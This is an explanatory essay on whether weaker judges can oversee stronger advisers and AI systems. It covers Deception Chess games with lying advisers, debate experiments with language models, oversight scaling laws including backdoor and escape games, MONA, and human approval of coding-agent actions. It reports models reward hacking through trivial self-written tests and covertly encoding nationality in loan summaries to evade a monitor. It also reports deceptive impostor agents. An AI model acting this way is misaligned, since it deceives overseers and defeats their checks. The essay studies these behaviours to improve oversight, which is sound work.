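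## Whether a weaker player can choose between stronger advisers

A person who can't judge a move alone may be able to judge it after hearing stronger players argue about it. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The two debaters defend opposite answers, so if one lies, the other has a reason to expose the lie in a way the judge can follow. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question only one adviser, who defends an answer that may be wrong.

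In chess, an argument between two advisers could save the judge an enormous amount of work. With about 35 legal moves per position, there are roughly 2.8 million billion ways to play the next ten moves (five for each side). Advisers who disagree about a move need to show the judge only one of these sequences. The adviser who likes the move plays on for that side, the critic plays for the opponent, and the judge looks at the resulting position. If both advisers have chosen well, that position is a fair test of the original move.

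The judge still has to evaluate the final position. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but if the line ends in a quiet position where one side has slightly better pawns, a weak judge may understand it no better than the position where the line began.

### Choosing between two computers

Choosing between advisers can go wrong even when the advice is honest. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes an early experiment in which Althöfer gave the same position to two mid-range chess computers and chose between their moves. If they agreed, he had to play that move. The team won 7 games and lost 13 against eight German club players.

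Althöfer published one of the losses with both computers' suggestions, which differed on 21 of White's 33 moves. On move 28 he chose one computer's knight move and overlooked a queen sacrifice that threatened checkmate. The other computer's suggestion would have left the position unclear. Three moves earlier, a rook move would have won, but neither computer suggested it.

Althöfer (1998) beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, by choosing from moves that two programs proposed. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* describes the human in such teams as an amateur. The win doesn't show how much Althöfer's choices added, because one of the programs might have beaten Yusupov alone.

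A commenter on LessWrong suggested a test in which a person plays many games with two engines of different strength as advisers, without knowing which is stronger. If the person could tell good suggestions from bad ones, the team's rating would be close to that of a team with only the stronger engine. The commenter also wondered whether people would side with the weaker engine because its moves looked more like their own. That tendency could be a serious problem if one engine were superhuman and the other ordinary.

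### The first game of Deception Chess

In a Facebook post in October 2023, Yudkowsky proposed testing whether people play better chess with advice from three experts when two of them are lying. He wanted to know whether people could rely on AI for alignment research without being able to trust it. Zane, a LessWrong user, turned the idea into a game called Deception Chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

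*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser and two users called Aphyer and Adam were the liars. Zane estimated the US Chess Federation rating of the player, Alex, at roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers' ratings at up to 1500 or 1600. Alex played against Komodo 12, a Chess.com program nominally rated 1600, though Zane thought it played at only 1200 to 1300. Alex discussed the moves with the advisers in a chat room and used about two and a half of the three hours allowed for the whole game.

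Alex won. By Zane's estimates, Alex would have scored only between 5% and 15% against Komodo on his own, so the advice probably helped. But Komodo played badly, giving away a pawn for nothing on move 28.

White's first big mistake was 17.d6, a pawn move that Adam suggested. Zane could have objected but didn't notice Black's best reply. Four moves later Zane recommended 21.Qd5. Aphyer warned that the queen might get trapped there and that the move was probably a plot. Alex played the more passive 21.Qd3 instead. Aphyer had thought 21.Qd5 was clearly best and had invented the danger to mislead Alex. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that 21.Qd3 was the best move.

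On move 30 Zane proposed pushing a pawn to f7, where Black could capture it, to reach a simpler ending that White would win. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex instead played 30.Qc6, which also won easily, then pushed the same pawn one move later. Rejecting the good advice did no harm here, but an honest adviser whose best ideas look like traps will often have trouble persuading anyone. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest such moves.

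At the end, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but Komodo collapsed before he got the chance. White made 37 moves. If a liar gives sound advice on 36 of them and recommends one losing blunder, a player who tracks each adviser's record will rate the liar 97% reliable just before losing the game.

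Alex had mostly tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, so he could win while trusting the wrong adviser. He said the advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered. This supports the idea that judging moves is easier than finding them, at least when the advisers are rated several hundred points higher.

He also relied on moves that all three advisers supported. Unanimous advice can still be bad even though one adviser is always honest, because that adviser can be wrong and a liar who notices the mistake can agree with it. By Aphyer's account, Zane and Adam both favoured 21.Qd5. If Aphyer had understood the position better, he could have supported it too, and Alex would have had a unanimous recommendation for a move that might have lost the game.

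Zane called the result encouraging but doubted that it would generalise. The gap in skill was small, the game lasted one sitting, and a capable deceiver would not correct another adviser's mistake by accident. The liars had also spent half the game giving mostly good advice. Zane organised only two games, so longer ones with more participants never took place.

### The second game

Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess. He played Komodo 10, which had a nominal rating of 1400. His advisers, rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, were Conor, who was honest, and Blake and Henri, who were lying. Max again had three hours and used a little over two.

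On move 22, Blake told Max to capture a rook in the corner with his knight. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the group was worried about time and Max took the rook immediately. White then captured Max's queen and checkmated him on move 34. The refutation was only one move long, so even a beginner could have checked it by looking at what White could capture next.

After the game, Max said he had been sure that Blake was lying but hadn't realised there were two liars. When Zane told him, he named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. Max identified the liars better than Alex did but still lost. Players need to know whom to distrust before they act, and even then a liar's suggestion may be the best one available.

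Zane blamed the defeat mainly on time pressure and also mentioned Max's trouble with chess notation. Max twice played a move other than the one his advisers seem to have intended. One commenter replied that these problems belonged in the experiment, because people supervising advanced AI will also be short of time and confused about basics, and good advisers should prevent such errors. Another objected that a beginner who misreads the moves would lose even with three honest advisers.

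Giving the same beginner three honest advisers in other games would help settle this. If he still lost, the lying advisers would not be the main problem. Without that comparison, one win and one loss are very weak evidence about the effect of deception, especially since the players, opponents and advisers all differed.

The wider gap in skill changed how the advisers argued. They could hardly discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max, so they talked about general strategy. This made it harder for Conor to show why his suggestions were better, which worried Zane. One commenter thought that debate fails when the gap is large, because both sides can quote sound general principles and only the details of the position determine which ones apply.

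### Readers judge two debates

In *AI debate* (November 2023), Richard Willis, another LessWrong user, posted a quiz for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com. He asked them to choose between moves recommended by imaginary AI advisers, some of them deceptive. He wrote all the advisers' arguments himself.

In one position, readers saw a finished debate in which adviser A wanted Black to move the queen to c5 and adviser B wanted to exchange queens at once. A was right, although B's move also left Black better off. Only two of the five readers who answered chose A. The three who chose B included the two strongest, rated 2100 and 1900 on different scales. Five people guessing would get two or three right on average, so the arguments did not visibly help.

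Neither correct answer came from following A's argument. One reader leaned towards A because B had not considered all of White's replies. The other reasoned that the exchange looked like a natural human move, so Willis had probably picked the position because an engine preferred something else. This second reader was only about 60% confident, and Willis pointed out an error in his chess analysis.

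A reader rated about 1450 first favoured A, the honest adviser, whose suggestion was close to his own idea. He then tried to check A's long sequence of moves, but the argument was too detailed for him to follow, so he began to suspect a trick and switched to B. He would probably have had the same trouble with B's analysis if he had checked it first.

The same reader tried a second position in which he could question the advisers. C recommended moving the h-pawn to h3 to protect another pawn, while D recommended pushing it to h4. He asked several questions and pretended he was about to ignore them both. He ended up 75% confident in D, who was lying. An engine gave White an advantage of about two pawns after h3 and Black an advantage of about two pawns after h4. The only other reader to answer leaned towards C, the correct choice.

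D claimed that Black couldn't capture the pawn on g4 after h4, because White would win a rook for a minor piece (a bishop or knight). White did gain material in that line, so the part of D's claim that a weak player could check was true. But Black had a much better position. The reader studied the line with an engine afterwards and still couldn't see why Black was better, even six moves later.

While discussing another move, C had mentioned a nearly identical sequence in which White won material and still stood slightly worse. This was a useful warning about h4, which C hadn't been asked about, but the reader didn't connect the two. Willis thought that asking C about D's tactical claim would have revealed the disagreement, but that the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

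### When an argument exposes a bad move

Argument works best when a mistake has a short, forced refutation that ends in something the judge understands, such as checkmate or the loss of a queen. A dishonest adviser can't rebut such a line. Conor had one against Blake's move and needed only a minute of Max's attention. In the fifth game of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the commentators who had found the winning line in the corner could have shown it to a weaker player in the same way.

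For most strange but good moves, the honest adviser has much less to show the judge. Suppose a liar had attacked AlphaGo's move 37 by pointing out that it gave Lee a deep strip of territory, which any amateur could see. The honest adviser would have had to answer that influence over the centre would be worth more over the next 50 to 100 moves. The judge would have lacked the experience to weigh that forecast against the visible loss of territory.

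The advisers could play the game to its end. Anyone can read the result, but it is a poor measure of a small mistake. If a move lowers the chance of winning from 80% to 74%, the advisers would have to play about 770 games after that move and 770 after the better one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to be equally strong, or the results would partly reflect which adviser was stronger.

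A liar can also exploit the judge's limits by raising dangers that nobody can rule out quickly. Aphyer called his warning about the trapped queen a "random unfalsifiable" worry, and it worked. Researchers who study debate call a related difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an argument is persuasive but flawed, and too long or complicated for the judge to evaluate, like a long chess variation with one bad move hidden in it.

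### Tests with language models

In early experiments on debate, the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate often helped because an honest adviser could quote a passage that settled the matter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in one such study, many people who judged wrongly under consultancy did so because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In chess, the judge sees the whole board, and the difficulty is working out what follows from it.

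Kenton and colleagues moved closer to that situation in 2024 by having weak language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the earlier experiments, and when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

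They scored the judges by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). For the verdict "wrong", P is the share of "wrong" verdicts that are accurate, and R is the share of wrong solutions that were judged "wrong". They calculated F1 the same way for "correct" and averaged the two, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Strong model and weaker judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model / judge | Change in score with a critic |
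|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many good ones as before. In the terms used for chess experts, the critic reduced misses without adding false alarms. An overseer of a system that seldom errs needs this combination, because false alarms easily outnumber real mistakes. The strong models in these experiments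 failed on a quarter or more of the problems, so the results don't show whether the combination would hold at such low error rates.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited, because the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had nearly the same gap but different results. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims. Judges in the successful pairs did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so these results can't show which matters more.

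Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, which suggests that a judge needs to hear about a specific flaw more than a debate over it. Nobody in this experiment was told to lie, and critics said what they thought of the solution, so the result applies to fallible advisers but is little evidence about someone like Aphyer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with one copy assigned a false claim. The study recruited 507 people across five experiments, and about half of the judges started from a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas accuracy after consultancy was about 50%.

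The improvement is evidence for debate, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with that many people the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs but did not clearly make people more accurate than a coin toss. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

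Weak judges may do better if the advisers first try to settle their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two advisers work through their differences step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A joint conclusion is easier to follow than a dispute, but Alex would also have received one if all three advisers had backed 21.Qd5. It therefore offers little protection when the advisers share an error or one of them is willing to leave an error unchallenged.

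### As the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses four games to estimate how quickly supervision fails as the supervised model becomes stronger. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, a model inspects a program for a planted flaw. In Wargames, a role-play, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters.

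Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the party trying to defeat oversight. As in chess, the difference between the two sides' ratings gives the overseer's chance of success. The researchers then plotted both ratings against a measure of general ability, taken from a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also considers oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Each smaller step is easier, but every step has to work. Three independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first and last models, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

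At this gap, the judge's estimated advantage over a coin toss in Debate is less than two percentage points. Debate still looks far safer than the other three games because guessing wins half of all debates but almost never works in the others.

The ratings for Debate were more encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. If that held elsewhere, improving the judge would help more than using a weaker adviser. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, neither side's rating changed much with ability. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, but stronger attackers mainly produced more backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to notice.

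### Impostors in a group of chess advisers

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, measured how a lying adviser affects the quality of chess moves. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. On each turn, a full-strength Stockfish supplied four unlabelled candidate moves, ranging from best to worst. Each agent analysed one move, read the other analyses and made a recommendation, and then the team voted. An impostor gave false analyses and argued for a weak but not obviously terrible move.

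The researchers also trained a small language model to read the discussion and estimate the probability that each agent was an impostor. Its estimates were based on how the agents argued and didn't require knowing the best move. In some games the agents saw its report before voting, and in some games their instructions warned them that an impostor might be present. Each setting had 20 games. The scores below are the team's final advantage in hundredths of a pawn.

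| Team | Median final score, no report | Median final score, with report | Best move chosen, no report | Best move chosen, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, no warning | +198 | +93 | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| All honest, warned | +46.5 | +33 | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Impostor, no warning | −284.5 | +30.5 | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| Impostor, warned | +145 | +31.5 | 66.9% | 68.0% |

The impostor made the team miss the best move about one extra time in every 13, which was enough to turn a comfortable advantage into a losing position. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest player did much less damage, leaving a median score of +91. As with Aphyer's plan, a few well-chosen bad suggestions can do more harm than many mediocre ones.

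When a team included an impostor and nobody had warned the agents, showing them the report nearly restored the usual share of best moves. In unwarned honest teams, the report lowered the final score by about a pawn but barely changed the share of best moves. In warned honest teams, it had little effect on either. Agents read too much into the report, and some took a low probability of lying as a sign that a teammate was good at chess. In unwarned honest teams, agents who had recommended the best move against the majority gave in 31% of the time without the report and 85% of the time with it.

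Small differences between the final scores may not be meaningful. Warned teams with an impostor finished about a pawn better than warned teams without one, although both chose the best move 66.9% of the time. There is no obvious reason an impostor would help, and over 20 games the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 61% of the impostors when the researchers asked it to pick them out from complete discussions. The small detector flagged the strongest impostors in only 34% of their turns, but it had many turns to catch them. In another version, the same agent was the impostor throughout the game, and the detector silently removed any agent it rated more likely than not to be lying. It removed the impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and removed only one honest agent across all 20 games. The median score rose to +262, about the same as an honest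 team's.

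## People approving the actions of more capable AI systems

AlphaGo didn't need anyone's approval to play move 37, so Michael Redmond's first reaction to it had no effect on the game. But when a person must approve an AI system's actions in advance, a false alarm blocks a good action and a miss allows a harmful one.

Suppose Redmond had held a veto over AlphaGo's moves. If he had rejected every move that looked wrong to him, AlphaGo would still have been formidable, because it could have picked the best of the moves he accepted, but it would have lost the good moves he couldn't recognise. If he had approved everything because the program was stronger than he was, he would have stopped none of its errors, including move 79 in the fourth game. He could have acted only on his strongest objections, but a veto is worthwhile only when the objection is likely enough to be right, or the possible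 harm is large enough, to justify the risk of blocking a good move.

### Training a system to take steps people can foresee

One way to ease the dilemma is to train the system to seldom propose actions its overseer can't judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step that looks harmless can set up a later one.

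At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps,

where s is the current situation and r is the immediate reward. MONA favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training ignores what happens later, so any foresight it rewards has to come from the overseer. If a step would pay off for reasons the overseer can't see, it earns nothing extra, and the system has no incentive to learn it.

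In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another when its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. With MONA and the same rewards, the model's measured reward was lower but its code was better. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

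In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, where a monitor didn't detect it. It described a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English teacher with the same finances as having "very little disposable income". A reviewer would probably have approved either summary. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its results.

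MONA stops working if approval depends on what happens next. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen model later decided the loan, the coded summaries reappeared. Outcomes and later evaluations help check an expert's verdict on a Go move, but a system trained on outcomes can learn any trick that produces the rewarded ones.

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because its foresight surprised people. KataGo later evaluated a more ordinary move as about as good, so AlphaGo would have lost almost nothing without move 37. It would probably have lost more by missing the many small long-term gains that, according to Wu, let engines outplay people.

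In Go, the reward measures exactly what the designers want, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning is a good one. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or an exploit of a flaw in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues argue that we can't assume people can tell which. Their training method, MONA, avoids such exploits but also rules out the discoveries. They didn't recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

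The overseer still has to judge each step. A model can cheat within one step, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers, and it still has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small the steps would have to be for strongly superhuman systems.

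The method also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the strictest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues consider this too restrictive and think overseers should often predict how useful a step will be if the system continues the work. They argue that evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing it, and Leike's optimism is based on the same principle.

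### When people overrule a better algorithm

Courts, employers and hospitals already let people overrule algorithms that predict better than many of those people do. The gap in ability is much smaller than the one between AlphaGo and a Go professional, and the people often have information the algorithm lacks. Human overrides should therefore be more likely to help in these settings than in Go.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more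 people. Because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could use other judges' decisions to estimate how the defendants a judge detained would have behaved if released.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. The better and worse judges used the information available to the algorithm in similar ways, so the difference seems to come from information only the judges could see. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

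A Go commentator has no information about the game that AlphaGo lacks, because both see the whole board. But a person overseeing an AI system at work may have information the system lacks, such as what a customer really wants or which files a colleague still needs. An objection based on such knowledge deserves more weight than a feeling that the system's plan is odd.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined a job test that 15 firms introduced for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was available. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Some of the applicants they passed over were hired later, and greens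 who had first lost out to reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds.

The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. The results were similar when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at hiring rounds with enough green applicants to fill every job. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, but where the firms measured output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions improved it.

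In radiology, the results depend on the kind of error the AI makes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Giving them the patient's clinical history did help. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

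In a Swedish breast-screening trial, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a panel discussed the cases that any of them flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that the panel called back 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Of the women called back, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* presents this as a sign that doctors trust the AI less. But the 22% could be high partly because the panel picked out the AI's most convincing flags. We can't tell whether the panel rejected too many without knowing how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI flags it dismissed.

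Radiologists can also trust an AI too much when it flags nothing. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. Radiologists working alone found 71% of those cancers, while those using the AI found 39%. In another 14 cases, where the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists who used it were correct more often than those who didn't. The radiologists using the AI seem to have examined what it flagged and paid less attention to the rest. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time could make the same error, because a request to delete a file wouldn't show that the agent had forgotten to make a backup.

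Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, report enough data to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which the research on games does not. Four radiologists reviewed first readings made by either a colleague or an AI that was less accurate than the colleagues. Of the 1,760 first readings, 446 were wrong. The radiologists corrected 213 of these, a hit rate of 48%, and reversed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

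These figures, which combine human and AI first readers, imply that 76% of the reversals were right, but only because the first reader was wrong a quarter of the time. If the first reader erred in 1% of cases and the second readers still reversed the same shares of wrong and right readings, about 8.5% of their reversals would be right. The radiologists' reversals would then do more harm than good unless a missed error was much worse than a wrong reversal.

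The second readers fixed a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the reading came from the AI, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know the source. The extra suspicion was appropriate here because the AI was relatively weak. An overseer who became suspicious while working with a weak system would have to be less so with a strong one.

An algorithm can also influence people by making it riskier for them to disagree. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. An official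 may therefore approve a recommendation because a mistake is less risky for them if the algorithm made it too.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents produce far more approval decisions than courts or hospitals do. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and has traditionally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, a user who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

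Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The experiment mainly tested attention, because the commands were meant to be recognisably dangerous. Most testers could presumably have spotted the danger by reading the request carefully. Redmond had a different problem with move 37, which he examined closely and still couldn't evaluate. An overseer of a very capable system could have both problems.

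Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they caught about 17%. After 50 or more requests, they caught about 5%. Anthropic calls the general problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since people who click through requests quickly will reach their fiftieth sooner.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less often. Its account of the experiment gives the 89% figure but leaves out how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked, so the comparison is incomplete.

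Many users avoid the decision. In the same report, Anthropic says 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises a report Anthropic published in February 2026, new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9% over a similar range of experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces parts of the report, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval is the default. Some of the change may therefore come from people adjusting the product to suit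 their preferences.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. If so, they have moved from approving every action to watching for signs of trouble. This saves attention, but it works only if they can see the trouble and stop the agent before it does harm. The figures don't show how many interruptions were justified.

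### Judging research, and checking proofs

A wrong decision about a research proposal can waste months, and the result may still not show whether the proposal was a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

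The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers its assigned question.

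Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the final figure of 77% applies only to pairs with a clear gap in scores. An overseer who has to approve every proposal can't leave out the close cases. These figures also measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

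*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers people published in 2026. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Presentation is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI's proposal will work.

Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored lowest on expected success, and *IdeaTaste* suggests that they were weak directions, not missed opportunities. That is plausible, but "expected success" is a judgment made before the outcome is known. Professionals shown a superhuman opening in 2015 might also have given it their lowest scores.

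In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an AI model had written on unsolved mathematics problems, and withdrew three a day later over a sign error. Someone quoted in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* expects that people will find more errors. Three is therefore a minimum for the number of flawed manuscripts, and the total is unknown.

In mathematics, a computer check can sometimes replace an expert's real-time judgment. A program such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, even if the proof is far beyond what human experts can judge. A sign error that makes a step invalid would cause the check to fail.

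People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If the original problem is to show that infinitely many numbers have some property, but the formal version requires only one, the computer will accept a correct proof of the easier claim. Checking a statement of a few lines is usually much easier than checking a hundred pages of argument, though people also need to check the definitions the statement relies on. The computer check also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

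Tests do a similar job for software, but they are weaker because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift in software engineering from people checking an agent's work to relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. An agent that writes its own tests may be able to make them trivial, as the model in the MONA experiment could, whereas a system doesn't control the rules of a proof checker.

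### How other work differs from a board game

People can agree on who won a Go game even when they disagree about a move. Most work has no agreed score, so an overseer's mistakes are harder to discover and correct. It is also less reasonable to trust the system without such a score. AlphaGo's training rewarded exactly what its designers wanted, while an agent trained on an approximate reward may go wrong more often, especially when it does something people don't understand. If an expert caught 80% of mistakes and objected to 5% of good actions, 13.9% of the expert's objections would be right if 1% of the system's actions were mistakes, and 64% would be right if 10% were.

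A blunder in Go can at worst lose the game, but deleting a database or leaking a password can do lasting damage. This strengthens the case for a veto, because letting a serious mistake through becomes much worse than delaying a good action. When consequences are slow to appear, overseers don't get the quick feedback that Go players get from engines, and they can easily approve something because nothing bad has happened yet.

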